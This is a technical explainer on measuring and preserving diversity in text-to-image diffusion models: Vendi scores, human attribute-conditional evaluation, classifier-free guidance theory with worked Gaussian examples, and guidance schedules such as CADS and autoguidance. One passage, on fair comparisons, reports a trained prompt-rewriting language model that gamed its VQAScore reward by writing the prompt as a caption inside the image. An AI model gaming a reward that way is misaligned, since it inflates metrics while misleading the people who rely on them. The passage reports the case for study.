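The ordinary score is the limit as q approaches 1. With q = 0.1, the ten dogs score 1.90, so the greyhound counts for much more. As q approaches infinity, the score approaches 1.11 and mainly reflects the duplicates. The paper recommends a small q for measuring diversity and an infinite q for detecting duplicates.

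### Which differences should count?

The result also depends on which differences the similarity function measures. *GeoDiv* (2026), a study of how generators depict different countries, found that the Vendi score correlated moderately with variety in the main object and only weakly with variety in the background. Such a score might rise when the dogs vary in breed but change little when the scenes vary between summer and winter.

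People also struggle to judge which set of images is more diverse if nobody tells them what to look for. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested this using image sets with known answers. One set might contain roses in eight colours, and another eight kinds of red flower. If the attribute was colour, the roses were the more diverse set. Raters comparing sets of four images were correct only 30.0 per cent of the time when they weren't told the attribute, and 82.5 per cent of the time when the question named it.

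The low figure means that "which set is more diverse?" has no definite answer until someone names an attribute, not that the raters judged badly. Someone who doesn't know that the comparison is about colour can reasonably call eight kinds of flower more varied than eight roses.

Raters found sets of eight images harder to judge. Naming the attribute raised their accuracy from 26.7 to only 53.3 per cent, but it reached 77.9 per cent when they also had to count the different colours or materials in each set. The main study used this counting method with sets of eight and 86 pairs of concept and attribute, such as an apple and its colour. It compared each of five generators with every other, and five raters judged each comparison. Including the pilot, the researchers collected 24,591 annotations, and agreement between raters was high (a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement).

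To rank the generators, Albuquerque and colleagues counted the concepts on which each one won and tested whether its win rate differed from one half. With 86 concepts and no ties, a generator would need about 53 wins to pass at the 95 per cent level. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 ranked highest, as no other generator was significantly more diverse than either. DALL-E 3 was significantly more diverse than Imagen 2.5 only, and Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 were not significantly more diverse than any other generator. A table in the appendix orders these three differently, so only the top two places are secure.

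The human ratings also provided a test of the Vendi score. Among pairs that people had not called equal, a Vendi score with well-chosen embeddings matched the raters' choice of the more diverse set about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Agreement rose to about 80 per cent on the quarter of comparisons in which the raters' counts differed by more than four. So the score can detect a large loss of diversity but is unreliable for small differences. No embedding was good at identifying sets that people considered equally diverse.

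Despite this, Vendi scores put Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 in the leading group and contradicted none of the significant human results in the main comparison. Errors on single comparisons can cancel out over many concepts if they do not consistently favour one generator.

Albuquerque and colleagues tried to direct the embeddings towards the right attribute by giving a vision-language model a question such as "What is the color of the apple?" This did not work consistently better than an unrelated question about where the Eiffel Tower is, so the text seems to have had little effect on the embeddings. Using a model to compare the sets directly was more promising. When prompted to count the attribute's values, as the raters had done, Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate than the raters on the test sets with known answers, though these covered only ten concept-attribute pairs.

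In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) developed a similarity measure called TPIPS. They showed people three images and asked which was the odd one out in a named respect, such as lighting or pose. They then trained a vision-language model on about a million of these judgements to score how similar two images are in whatever respect the user names. Khanuja and colleagues combine TPIPS with the Vendi score to measure diversity along a requested attribute.

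### Bad images with good scores

Albuquerque and colleagues point out that pure noise is extremely diverse because no two noisy images are alike. They therefore checked prompt consistency for three of their generators and found the same average score for all three.

Generators in use rarely produce pure noise, but optimisation can push them towards it. Khanuja and colleagues trained a language model to turn one prompt into several for FLUX.2 [klein], a fast open generator, and rewarded it only for TPIPS diversity. The diversity score rose from 0.333 to 0.617 on a scale from 0 to 1, while VQAScore fell from 0.865 to 0.228. The images varied more because most no longer showed what the user had asked for. Smaller failures also increase diversity, as when a dog with five legs appears in a set of normal dogs.

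A set of images can have a high average consistency score even if one image fails to match the prompt, a problem that also affects the ranking of rewritten prompts. Developers can also report the lowest score in each set, averaged over prompts, and can train a generator to raise it. The lowest score tends to fall as sets get larger, so this measure too is comparable only between sets of the same size.

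### What a fair comparison needs

Most methods have a setting that trades consistency for diversity, such as the guidance scale, which sets the strength of classifier-free guidance. If one method gives more varied images and another more faithful ones, comparing them at a single setting each does not show which is better, because a different setting might reverse the result. A fair comparison requires running each method at many settings and plotting consistency against diversity. The Pareto frontier consists of the settings where neither property can improve without the other getting worse, and a better method moves this frontier towards higher consistency and diversity.

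Khanuja and colleagues compared the diversity and prompt consistency of two methods on Qwen-Image. CADS, which adds noise to the model's representation of the prompt, raised a normalised Vendi score, a measure of diversity, by 0.32 to 0.37. T-DIG, their own prompt-rewriting method, raised it by 0.21 to 0.39. The diversity gains look similar, but CADS lowered VQAScore, a measure of prompt consistency, by 0.08 to 0.11, while T-DIG lowered it by only 0.01 to 0.02.

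They also summarise each method by the VQAScore it loses per 0.1 of added diversity. CADS lost 0.029 and lowering the guidance scale lost 0.019, so CADS looks worse by this measure. The full curve is still needed to compare them, because lowering the guidance scale never added more than 0.13 of diversity, which was too little to reach the range in which CADS operated.

Each prompt also needs several seeds, because diversity cannot be measured from one image and consistency scores from one image per prompt are noisy. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on self-improving generators, estimated this noise at 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 points for FLUX.2 [klein]. Averaging over four seeds halved it to about 0.6 and 1.2 points. With four seeds, two versions of the FLUX model would still have to differ by about 3.3 points (1.96 × √2 × 1.2) for the gap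 to be significant at the usual 95 per cent level, if their errors are independent.

A comparison should not use the score that a method was trained to raise. When Khanuja and colleagues added VQAScore to their reward, along with a limit on prompt length, the language model learned to have the prompt written as a caption inside the picture. This inflated the consistency scores without improving the scene. The problem was visible in HPSv3, which fell from 12.34 to 11.38. They then added HPSv3 to the reward as well, so it could no longer serve as an independent check.

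The same concern applies to the main diversity result, because T-DIG was trained on TPIPS. On Qwen-Image, T-DIG beat CADS by 0.379 to 0.293 on TPIPS, which measures variety in the requested attribute, but lost by 0.452 to 0.540 on DreamSim, which measures variety of any kind. Human raters, whose judgements were not part of the training reward, saw more of the requested variety in T-DIG's images. Across four generators, their average scores were 7.4 to 8.3 out of 10 for T-DIG and 3.9 to 5.1 for CADS.

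## Why does stronger guidance make images more alike?

Developers usually make images follow a prompt more closely by raising the guidance scale, w, in classifier-free guidance (CFG), but this also tends to make the images more alike. Diversity falls partly because the target distribution under guidance is less diverse, and partly because the sampler doesn't reproduce that distribution accurately.

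### From a classifier to two predictions

CFG grew out of classifier guidance, which needs two networks: a generator and a classifier. The classifier takes a noisy picture z and returns p(c | z), the probability that it belongs to class c, such as "greyhound". By Bayes' rule, p(z | c) = p(z) · p(c | z) / p(c). Taking logarithms and then the gradient in z removes p(c), which doesn't depend on z:

∇ log p(z | c) = ∇ log p(z) + ∇ log p(c | z)

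A generator trained without labels can therefore produce greyhounds if the sampler adds, at every step, the direction in which the classifier's probability for "greyhound" rises fastest. In practice the pictures often matched the class poorly. As *Generative Models* (2026) recounts, the common remedy was to multiply the classifier's term by a factor w greater than 1:

guided score = ∇ log p(z) + w · ∇ log p(c | z)

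*Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) credits Dhariwal and Nichol with introducing large values of the guidance weight w in 2021. In the paper's toy experiments, different classifiers sent the same generator along entirely different paths. A larger w also pushed samples further from the decision boundary, the region where the classifier is unsure. A picture of a greyhound that looks a little like a whippet lies near that boundary, so strong guidance makes it less likely.

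In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), Ho and Salimans removed the classifier. They trained one network to make two predictions, one with the label and one with an empty label in its place. Bayes' rule, rearranged, gives the classifier's term as the difference between the two scores:

∇ log p(c | z) = ∇ log p(z | c) − ∇ log p(z)

Substituting this into the guided score gives the CFG formula:

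guided score = (1 − w) · unprompted score + w · prompted score

With w = 0 the sampler ignores the prompt, and with w = 1 it uses the plain prompted score. With w = 4 it takes the prompted score and adds three times the difference between the two. (Some papers write the scale as 1 + ω, so their ω is one less than w.)

Ho and Salimans described the effect as a trade-off between FID and the inception score. The inception score is high when a classifier recognises each image confidently and the images cover many classes. It does not reward variety within a class, so a generator could score very well with one perfect picture of each class. FID gets worse when that variety is missing. In this trade-off, the images become easier to recognise, but the set as a whole looks less like the real collection.

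Later measurements mostly agree. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found that both recall and the Vendi score fell on Stable Diffusion 1.4 as w rose from 3.5 to 7.5. Results from Jin and colleagues are less clear. They made 16 images for each of 1,000 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and computed the average squared LPIPS distance between the images. The distance barely changed, measuring 1.07, 1.10, 1.11 and 1.08 at w = 3, 5, 7 and 9. But they used only ten sampling steps, and image quality dropped sharply over the same range, with the average ImageReward score falling from 0.89 to 0.22. Damaged images can inflate a diversity score, so the nearly constant distance is weak evidence that useful variety survived.

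A higher guidance scale can make a generator more reliable without improving the result for every seed. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) compared guided and unguided samples using a classifier's probability for the requested class. Guidance improved results on average, but it lowered the probability for some samples at every scale tested.

### The nominal target

If the network's scores are exact, then at zero noise the guided score is the score of the distribution

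p(x)^(1−w) · p(x | c)^w

after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. This is the nominal target of CFG. Papers still use it to explain guidance: *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes CFG as approximate sampling from a sharpened distribution of this kind.

By Bayes' rule, the nominal target is also proportional to p(x) · p(c | x)^w. Suppose two pictures are equally probable without a prompt, but the probability of the prompt is 0.9 given the first and 0.6 given the second. Plain conditional sampling is then 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as likely to produce the first picture, which matches the prompt more clearly, as the second. With w = 4, this ratio becomes 1.5⁴, or about 5.

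So even a perfect sampler for the nominal target would lose some diversity. For "two dogs in a park", it would produce fewer pictures of dogs half hidden by fog. But if retrievers and greyhounds match the prompt equally well, the factor p(c | x)^w is the same for both, and their relative shares don't change with w. If guidance makes the greyhounds disappear, either the model associates the prompt more strongly with retrievers, or the sampler is not sampling from its nominal target.

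*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows that the sampler generally misses the target. To reach it, the sampler would need, at each noise level, the score of the target after adding that much noise. CFG instead adds noise to the prompted and unprompted distributions separately, then combines their scores. The order matters because raising a distribution to a power and then blurring it gives a different result from blurring it first. The two scores agree when no noise is left, but by then earlier steps have already moved the sample.

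### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose each image is a single number. Without a prompt, the numbers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With the prompt, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Suppose also that the guidance weight w is 4.

The nominal target is easy to find. Apart from a constant, its log-density is

−½ · [(1 − w) · x² + w · (x − 1)² / 0.25] = −½ · (13x² − 32x + 16)

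The target is a bell curve with mean 16/13 (about 1.23) and variance 1/13, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.28. It is already narrower than the prompted distribution and lies further from the unprompted one.

To find what the deterministic sampler produces, add noise of variance t. A bell curve with mean m and variance s² becomes one with variance s² + t, and its score is −(z − m)/(s² + t). The guided score is therefore

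−[(1 − w) · z/(1 + t) + w · (z − 1)/(0.25 + t)]

With t as the clock, the sampler follows dz/dt = −½ · guided score, starting at a very large t and running back to zero. Now take two runs with different seeds and let D be the gap between them. The constant terms cancel in the subtraction:

dD/dt = ½ · [w/(0.25 + t) + (1 − w)/(1 + t)] · D

The solution is

D(t) = k · (0.25 + t)^(w/2) · (1 + t)^((1−w)/2)

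for some constant k. When t is very large, this is close to k · √t. At t = 0 it equals k · 0.25^(w/2), or k · 0.5^w. The starting noise has standard deviation √t, and the sampler shrinks every gap by the same proportion, so the outputs have standard deviation

0.5^w

At w = 1, the spread is 0.5, which is correct for the prompted distribution. At w = 4, it is 0.0625, less than a quarter of the nominal target's 0.28. Solving the same equation for the mean gives 1.52. The table also includes results for the stochastic sampler, calculated the same way.

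| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | 0 | 1 |
| Prompted (w = 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nominal target, w = 4 | 1.23 | 0.28 |
| Stochastic sampler, w = 4 | 1.33 | 0.22 |
| Deterministic sampler, w = 4 | 1.52 | 0.0625 |

About 95 per cent of the deterministic sampler's outputs fall between 1.39 and 1.64, a range that contains only 12 per cent of the prompted distribution.

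The excess narrowing builds up at intermediate noise levels. At t = 1, the guided score pulls samples together with a strength (the coefficient of −z) of 4/1.25 − 3/2 = 1.7. The nominal target with the same noise would have variance 1/13 + 1, so its score would pull with a strength of only 0.93.

Bradley and Nakkiran solved a similar case in which both distributions have mean 0, the unprompted variance is 2 and the prompted variance is 1. By the argument above, the final variance for any two bell curves is the prompted variance to the power w times the unprompted variance to the power 1 − w. In their case this is 1^w · 2^(1−w) = 2^(1−w), which matches their result for the deterministic sampler. At w = 4, the variance is 0.125 for the deterministic sampler, 0.28 for their stochastic sampler and 0.4 for the nominal target.

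The example also shows that guidance breaks the equivalence between the two samplers. They are equivalent only when the score is that of the distribution the samples follow, and the guided score is not.

For the stochastic sampler, Bradley and Nakkiran proved that each infinitesimal CFG step is equivalent to an ordinary deterministic denoising step for the prompted distribution plus a step of Langevin dynamics, which moves a sample a little towards higher probability and adds a little noise. Enough Langevin steps at one noise level would bring the samples to the sharpened distribution for that level, with 2w − 1 in place of w. CFG takes only one such step before the noise level changes, so the samples don't reach that distribution.

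The two samplers appear to behave similarly under guidance in real image generators, despite the large difference in the table. Bradley and Nakkiran leave the reason open. In another experiment with three clusters, the difference shrank when the clusters overlapped more, so an example with isolated bell curves may exaggerate it.

One toy problem also suggests why people like guided images despite the distortion. The prompted distribution had twelve narrow clusters, one of which held almost half of the probability. A small network learned the score accurately near this dominant cluster and poorly elsewhere, so sampling without guidance produced errors in the sparse regions. With guidance at w = 3, almost all samples gathered around the dominant cluster. Here guidance improved quality by keeping samples away from the rare clusters, which also reduced variety.

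### Three stages in the loss of variety

A single Gaussian can show narrowing but not the loss of rare modes, because it has only one mode. Jin and colleagues therefore studied a prompted distribution with several modes. They assume that unprompted images follow a standard Gaussian and that the prompted modes are Gaussians that share a variance below 1. They use a flow model's noise schedule, assume exact scores and a deterministic sampler, and divide sampling into three stages.

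In the early stage, under heavy noise, the best guess at the clean picture is close to the weighted mean of the modes. Suppose greyhounds sit at −1 with a weight of 0.3 and retrievers at +1 with a weight of 0.7. The prompted guess is close to −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4 and the unprompted guess is close to 0, so the guided guess is about 0.4w. At w = 4 it is 1.6, further out than the retrievers. Jin and colleagues prove that guided samples are at first closer, on average, to this magnified mean than unguided ones. The pull makes samples approach the side of the heavier mode sooner and makes their values too large. With two equal modes on opposite sides of zero, the weighted mean is zero and this early pull disappears.

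The middle stage begins when the noise has fallen enough for the modes to separate. For two modes of unequal weight, Jin and colleagues prove that samples starting in some region reach the weaker mode at every guidance scale of 1 or more. They call guidance "neutral" at this stage because it does not remove the weaker mode's region of attraction, though the theorem does not guarantee that the region keeps its full size. Greyhounds become rare because the early pull has already moved most samples to the retrievers' side.

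In the late stage, each sample is close to one mode, and guidance strengthens the pull towards its centre. Two nearby samples end up closer together than they would without guidance, so poses and textures vary less. The one-dimensional example is a special case with a single mode, where two seeds end up an eighth as far apart at w = 4 as at w = 1. The samples contract only if the prompted cluster is narrower than the unprompted distribution. If both had a standard deviation of 1, the formula would give a final standard deviation of 1^w · 1^(1−w) = 1, and guidance would move the cluster without narrowing it.

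These theorems don't determine how many greyhounds disappear. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) derive an exact formula for the guided distribution in a related model. That model also has one unprompted Gaussian and several prompted ones, but they all have the same spread, and the prompted ones are equally far from the unprompted centre.

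Their solution shows that guidance magnifies each mode's offset from the centre by w. It also shows that the prompted modes would keep their original shares only if the starting noise had variance w. The sampler still supplies noise with variance 1, so it draws too few of the extreme starting values that lead to rare modes. For two well-separated modes on a line, this implies

share with guidance = Φ(√w · Φ⁻¹(share without guidance))

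where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below a. Take a mode with a 10 per cent share. Only the lowest tenth of the wider noise leads to it, which at w = 4 means values below −2.56. A standard Gaussian falls below −2.56 about once in 200 draws.

| Share without guidance | Share at w = 2 | Share at w = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 23% | 15% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

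In this model, a user who generates a few images at w = 4 would almost never see one from the 10 per cent mode, although no single step removes that mode. Modes of equal size keep their shares, as in the analysis by Jin and colleagues.

Pfrommer and colleagues describe the result as images concentrating around the one that the sampler would produce from zero noise. They prove an upper bound on this concentration and report a limited degree of it in large pretrained generators. Their model is much simpler than a real image distribution, so the percentages in the table illustrate the mechanism and do not predict how often a commercial generator will draw a greyhound.

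### Changing guidance partway through

If the three-stage account is right, the timing of guidance should matter as well as its strength. Jin and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with 50 sampling steps. They compared a constant high scale with two schedules that changed after the first fifth of the steps: early-high, which dropped from w = 9 to w = 3, and early-low, which rose from w = 3 to w = 9. For the prompt "A view of a bathroom that is clean", the constant high scale and the early-high schedule mostly gave rooms with large windows and cool colours, while the early-low schedule gave more varied rooms. When the prompt was for a parked bicycle, strong early guidance made almost every image show it from the side.

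The early-low schedule had stronger guidance on average over the 50 steps than the other schedule (7.8 against 4.2), yet its images varied more, so the total amount of guidance can't explain the difference. This comparison relies on the labels in the paper's main text, because the appendix seems to swap the descriptions of the two schedules. The evidence is also just a few sets of pictures, with no diversity score.

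A separate experiment tested the late stage. The researchers started from identical noise, added small random disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.04 after a fifth of the steps, and measured how much the finished images differed. One schedule kept w at 3 throughout. The other used 3 for the first fifth, 1 for the next two fifths and 5 for the rest, which also averages 3. The mean squared difference was 0.0103 with constant guidance and 0.0025 with strong late guidance. With strong late guidance, the flying cars in a futuristic city were nearly identical from one image to the next.

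The fourfold drop fits the theory, but it comes from a single prompt. The schedules also differed in the middle stage, where one used w = 3 and the other w = 1. The weaker guidance there may have reduced the disturbances' effect on the layout, so the strong late guidance may not explain the whole drop.

The theory suggests weak guidance at the start and end and strong guidance in the middle. Jin and colleagues built such a schedule, in which the scale rises linearly from 1 to 2w − 1 halfway through and then falls back towards 1, with an adjustment to keep the average at w. For w = 9, the peak is about 17. The results below use ten sampling steps. The diversity figures are again average squared LPIPS distances, and a lower FID is better.

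| Average w | Schedule | ImageReward | FID | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Constant | 0.89 | 28.3 | 1.07 |
| 3 | Time-varying | 0.86 | 27.9 | 1.09 |
| 9 | Constant | 0.22 | 39.0 | 1.08 |
| 9 | Time-varying | 0.93 | 30.3 | 1.22 |

The time-varying schedule's benefit is large at w = 9 and small at w = 3, and it also depends on the number of steps. With 20 steps at w = 9, constant guidance reached a diversity of 1.20, close to the time-varying schedule's 1.23, though its ImageReward score was still lower (0.82 against 1.05). Much of the damage in the ten-step comparison therefore came from combining strong guidance with coarse steps. The theory does not cover this case because it assumes infinitely small steps.

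The results of moving the guidance peak don't fit well with the emphasis on early guidance. At w = 7, diversity was 1.22 when guidance peaked one fifth of the way through and 1.16 when it peaked four fifths of the way through. The early peak also had a worse FID (31.7 against 27.1), so some of its measured variety may have been faults in the images.

### When high dimension removes the distortion

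By contrast, *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that, under its assumptions, CFG reproduces the prompted distribution correctly at any guidance scale as the number of dimensions goes to infinity.

They consider two equally common classes, each a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction. The means are m and −m, and the distance between them grows in proportion to √d. The prompt selects one class, and the unprompted distribution is the mixture of both. The scores are exact. If v is the variance of each class after adding noise, the difference between the prompted and unprompted scores for the class at m is

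(m/v) · (1 − tanh(z · m / v))

where z · m is the sum of the products of corresponding coordinates and tanh is a function that approaches 1 for large positive values. Guidance multiplies this difference by w − 1 and adds it to the prompted score.

Under heavy noise the class is still undecided, z · m / v is small, and guidance pushes the sample towards m. Once the noisy picture clearly belongs to the right class, z · m is of order d. When d is large and v has fallen well below it, the tanh is almost exactly 1 and the unprompted score equals the prompted one, because the other class is no longer a plausible origin for the picture. From then on, guidance has no effect at any w, and plain conditional sampling fills in everything that varies within the class. Guidance acts only along the line through the two means, so the spread in all other directions is correct at every noise level.

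When d is finite, the mean overshoots by a relative amount of order 1/√d, and the variance along the line between the classes is too small. In simulations with 10,000 samples and w as high as 16, Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues saw clear overshoot in two dimensions and almost none in 200.

This result doesn't settle the matter for real images, even though they have hundreds of thousands of dimensions, because high dimension alone doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose a picture has d coordinates and each independently follows the one-dimensional example. The scores then separate by coordinate, so at w = 4 every coordinate ends with a standard deviation of 0.0625, whether d is one or a million.

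The analyses reach different results because they assume different relations between the prompted and unprompted distributions. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues treat the prompted distribution as one component of the unprompted mixture, so the two scores match once the sample reaches that component, and guidance stops having an effect. Jin and colleagues, like Pfrommer and colleagues, model unprompted images as a single broad Gaussian. The score of that Gaussian never matches the score of a particular cluster, so guidance keeps changing the sample until the end.

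Dimension still matters when the class is part of the mixture. Bradley and Nakkiran simulated two such classes in one dimension, with means at −3 and 3. Both samplers shifted the mean, and the deterministic one produced a lopsided distribution. So the distortion vanishes when the class is a component of the unprompted mixture, the classes are far apart, and the dimension is high.

The worked analysis also gives each class only one mode. It can therefore show that variation within that mode remains, but not whether a less common kind of image, such as greyhounds for the prompt "two dogs in a park", still appears. Jin and colleagues attribute the loss of these less common images to the early stage, when guidance is active in both theories.

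The assumption made by Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues is more natural for a perfect model, because the collection of all pictures is a mixture of the pictures that fit each caption, and an exact unprompted score would describe that mixture. Pfrommer and colleagues reply that real unprompted generators are far from perfect and make much poorer images than prompted ones. When they plotted samples from ten ImageNet classes, the prompted samples formed more distinct groups. On this view, a single broad Gaussian better approximates what the network has learned.

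Real generators show some of the behaviour that each theory predicts. In two class-conditional and two text-to-image models, Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues found that the difference between the scores rose and then declined during sampling, as their theory requires. Yet images were less diverse under ordinary CFG than they could have been. On DiT-XL/2, an ImageNet generator, recall, which measures diversity, was 0.575 with ordinary CFG and 0.596 with a version that weakens guidance as the two scores approach each other.

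Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance as Variance Matching*, investigated what makes up the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions. They trained a small ImageNet generator twice with different random seeds, and used a much larger network to approximate the correct prediction. At noise strengths above about 5, the difference came almost entirely from the label. Below about 3, it was smaller than the small network's own error, and the share that changed with the training seed had grown from 17 to 42 per cent. The information from the label had largely gone by then, much as the high-dimensional theory predicts, but guidance still had a difference to magnify because the network was imperfect.

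Guidance applied only at the lower noise levels improved FID by 4 to 10 per cent, and guidance applied only at the higher levels made it worse. This is consistent with the claim that guidance does harm early in sampling, when noise is high, though FID doesn't separate lost diversity from other kinds of harm.

Backour and colleagues also doubt that guidance works by sharpening the distribution or by correcting the network's predictions. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the published scale of 4.5 increased the prediction error at every step, by up to four times. They propose that guidance improves images by restoring variance, because the network's best guesses vary less than the pictures they average over. When they chose the guidance scale w so that the guesses varied as much as real pictures, they got 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, close to the published 7.5.

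This is consistent with the loss of diversity, because the variance here is that of single-step guesses across a whole collection. The spread of these guesses can return to that of the collection while finished images for a single prompt become more alike.

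## Can guidance be changed so that less diversity is lost?

Lowering the guidance scale, w, restores some variety, but the images then follow their prompts less closely. *Guidance Matters* (2026), a critical study of how researchers test guidance methods, measured this trade-off on SDXL. As w rose from 5.5 to 10, the alignment score rose from 0.564 to 0.594 and the diversity score fell from 0.440 to 0.404. A new form of guidance is an improvement only if it shifts this trade-off curve, since a user could otherwise get the same result by changing w.

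In theory, guidance could be changed so that less diversity is lost. In *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, Chen, Xu and Bu (2026) compared the sampler's output under constant guidance with the distribution it nominally targets, using a toy problem with two Gaussian clusters. At a similar level of consistency, the nominal target was closer to the original data than the sampler's output was.

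### Changing when guidance acts

The fixed scale w in the CFG formula can give way to a value w(t) that depends on the noise level.

The simplest change is interval guidance, which Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues proposed in 2024. It sets w(t) to a high value in a middle range of noise levels and to 1 elsewhere. Jiang and Ma (2026) write in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* that the original motive was that guidance is of little use at the highest and lowest noise levels. Interval guidance should also preserve more diversity according to the three-stage theory, in which early guidance steers samples away from rare modes and late guidance shrinks the variation within each mode.

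The one-dimensional example from the previous section shows how to tell a shift from a move along the curve. Suppose the sampler uses w = 4 only while the variance t of the noise is between 0.25 and 4. Solving the same equation gives a final standard deviation of

0.5 · (r(0.25) / r(4))^((w−1)/2), with r(t) = (0.25 + t)/(1 + t)

which is 0.5 · (0.4/0.85)^1.5, or about 0.16.

| Guidance | Mean | Standard deviation |
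|---|---|---|
| w = 4 throughout | 1.52 | 0.0625 |
| w = 4 in the middle interval only | 1.46 | 0.16 |
| w = 2.63 throughout | 1.47 | 0.16 |

Restricting guidance to an interval more than doubles the spread, but a constant scale of 2.63 has almost exactly the same effect. In this example, interval guidance only moves along the trade-off curve between control and diversity. Because the example has a single mode, it cannot show whether starting guidance late preserves a separate mode such as the greyhounds.

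Evidence from real generators is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that guidance in selected intervals can improve both image quality and coverage of the data. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (Bhat, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the lack of variety in current flow models, places interval guidance among methods that often add only marginal variety.

Jiang and Ma offer a more exact account of why timing matters. They proved that the deterministic sampler's output distribution is the nominal target multiplied, apart from a constant, by

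exp(−½ · w(w − 1) · ∫ g² · |prompted score − unprompted score|² dt)

The integral runs along the path that leads to each image, and g is again the rate at which the noising process adds noise. An image becomes rarer if its path crosses regions where the two scores disagree strongly. This penalty adds to the narrowing already in the nominal target.

When the scale varies, a related formula weights each moment of sampling by g² · (w(t) − 1). In a standard noising process g² varies about a hundredfold, so a constant scale gives far more weight to the noisiest steps. Jiang and Ma compensate with the schedule

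w(t) = 1 + C · (w̄ − 1) · (1 − a) · √a / g²

where w̄ sets the overall strength, C is a constant, and a runs from near 0 for pure noise to near 1 for a clean picture. Dividing by g² evens out the contributions. The factor √a favours steps at which some of the picture is visible, and 1 − a weakens guidance at low noise, where errors in the score grow. They report less colour saturation and a better balance of diversity and fidelity at high guidance strengths on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL, all of them older models.

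Chen and colleagues learn the schedule. They minimize

−λ · average of log p(prompt | image) + D(generated ‖ unprompted)

which amounts to bringing the sampler's output as close as possible to the nominal target of strength λ. Neither term is directly computable for finished images, but both can be written as sums over the sampling steps that use only the two scores. The algorithm generates images with the current schedule, estimates the sums, adjusts one weight per step, and repeats. On ImageNet and on captions from COCO, the learned schedules achieved what the paper calls "competitive or improved" trade-offs over constant guidance.

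Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the second term does not measure diversity. The term also uses the direction of the KL divergence that stays finite when a whole mode disappears, as in the earlier example of the missing terriers.

Other schedules adapt to the individual image. In *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules*, Pokle, Doucet and colleagues (2026) train a small network that picks w from the noise level, the prompt and the current noisy picture. A second network learns to distinguish guided noisy pictures from noised real ones, and the first learns to reduce the difference. The researchers report better results than hand-made schedules on text-to-image benchmarks, though their stated aim is closer alignment with the prompt. *Opening the Black Box of Classifier-Free Guidance via Information Bottleneck* (2026) describes a rule that switches guidance on when a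 statistic based on the sizes of the two scores crosses a threshold. For large batches, this rule reduces to guidance in a fixed interval.

### Changing what the prompted prediction is compared with

Guidance pushes the sampler away from a reference prediction, which need not be the unprompted one:

guided score = reference score + w · (prompted score − reference score)

Autoguidance, proposed by Karras, Aittala and colleagues in 2024, uses a weaker version of the same model as its reference, such as one with less training. If both models are given the prompt, the difference between their predictions reflects the quality of those predictions more than the content of the prompt. Guidance can then correct errors that both models make but that are larger in the weaker one.

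For example, suppose the true pictures for a prompt follow a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The strong and weak models have both learned the right mean, but their standard deviations are too wide, at 0.55 and 0.605. By the formula for two bell curves, guidance with w = 2 gives a standard deviation of 0.55² / 0.605, which is exactly 0.5. At w = 4 it gives 0.41, which is too narrow but still far wider than the 0.0625 that resulted from an unprompted reference with standard deviation 1. The mean stays at 1 in both cases. If the weak model made different mistakes from the strong one, guidance would magnify the difference without correcting anything.

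*Guidance Matters* points out that a suitable weak version of a published model is hard to find. Several methods therefore weaken the network during sampling. Self-attention guidance, perturbed-attention guidance and smoothed energy guidance blur or disturb the maps the network uses to relate parts of the picture to one another, and use the resulting prediction as an extra reference. These methods aim to make images look better. *STRIDE* (Yadav, Garg and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first two reduce diversity as a side effect, so using a different reference does not guarantee more varied images.

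### Adding noise to the prompt

CADS, which Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves the guidance formula alone and blurs the prompt. In simplified form, the network receives

prompt embedding + s(t) · random noise

where s(t) is large at the start and falls to zero as the picture forms. While the prompt is vague, the initial noise has more influence on the layout. The exact prompt then guides the later steps.

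The results of CADS depend heavily on the model. In *Breaking the Lock-in*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026) generated ten images for each of 1,000 ImageNet labels. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, CADS raised the Vendi score from 1.71 to 2.09, while the CLIP score, which measures alignment, fell only from 0.295 to 0.291. On SANA1.5, another text-to-image model, the Vendi score rose from 1.59 to 2.32, but precision, the share of images that resemble real ones, fell from 0.79 to 0.40. Yadav and colleagues found a worse failure on SD3.5 Turbo, a faster version that needs only four steps. The Vendi score rose from 2.5 to 5.9, but the CLIP score (here multiplied by 100) fell from 26.8 to 22.6, and no setting they tried raised it to 23. Much of the added variety came from images that no longer matched the prompt.

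### DAVE: weakening what all seeds share

Kwon and colleagues looked inside the network for the loss of variety. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are transformers, which divide the noisy picture into patches and represent each patch by a token, a long list of numbers. A series of blocks updates these tokens at every sampling step. In one block of Stable Diffusion 3, they averaged the tokens over the whole picture and compared the averages across 100 seeds per prompt. The averages were almost identical in the first few steps, with a cosine similarity of 0.975, which fell to 0.756 in the last steps. In those first steps, the averages also made up about half of the signal's energy.

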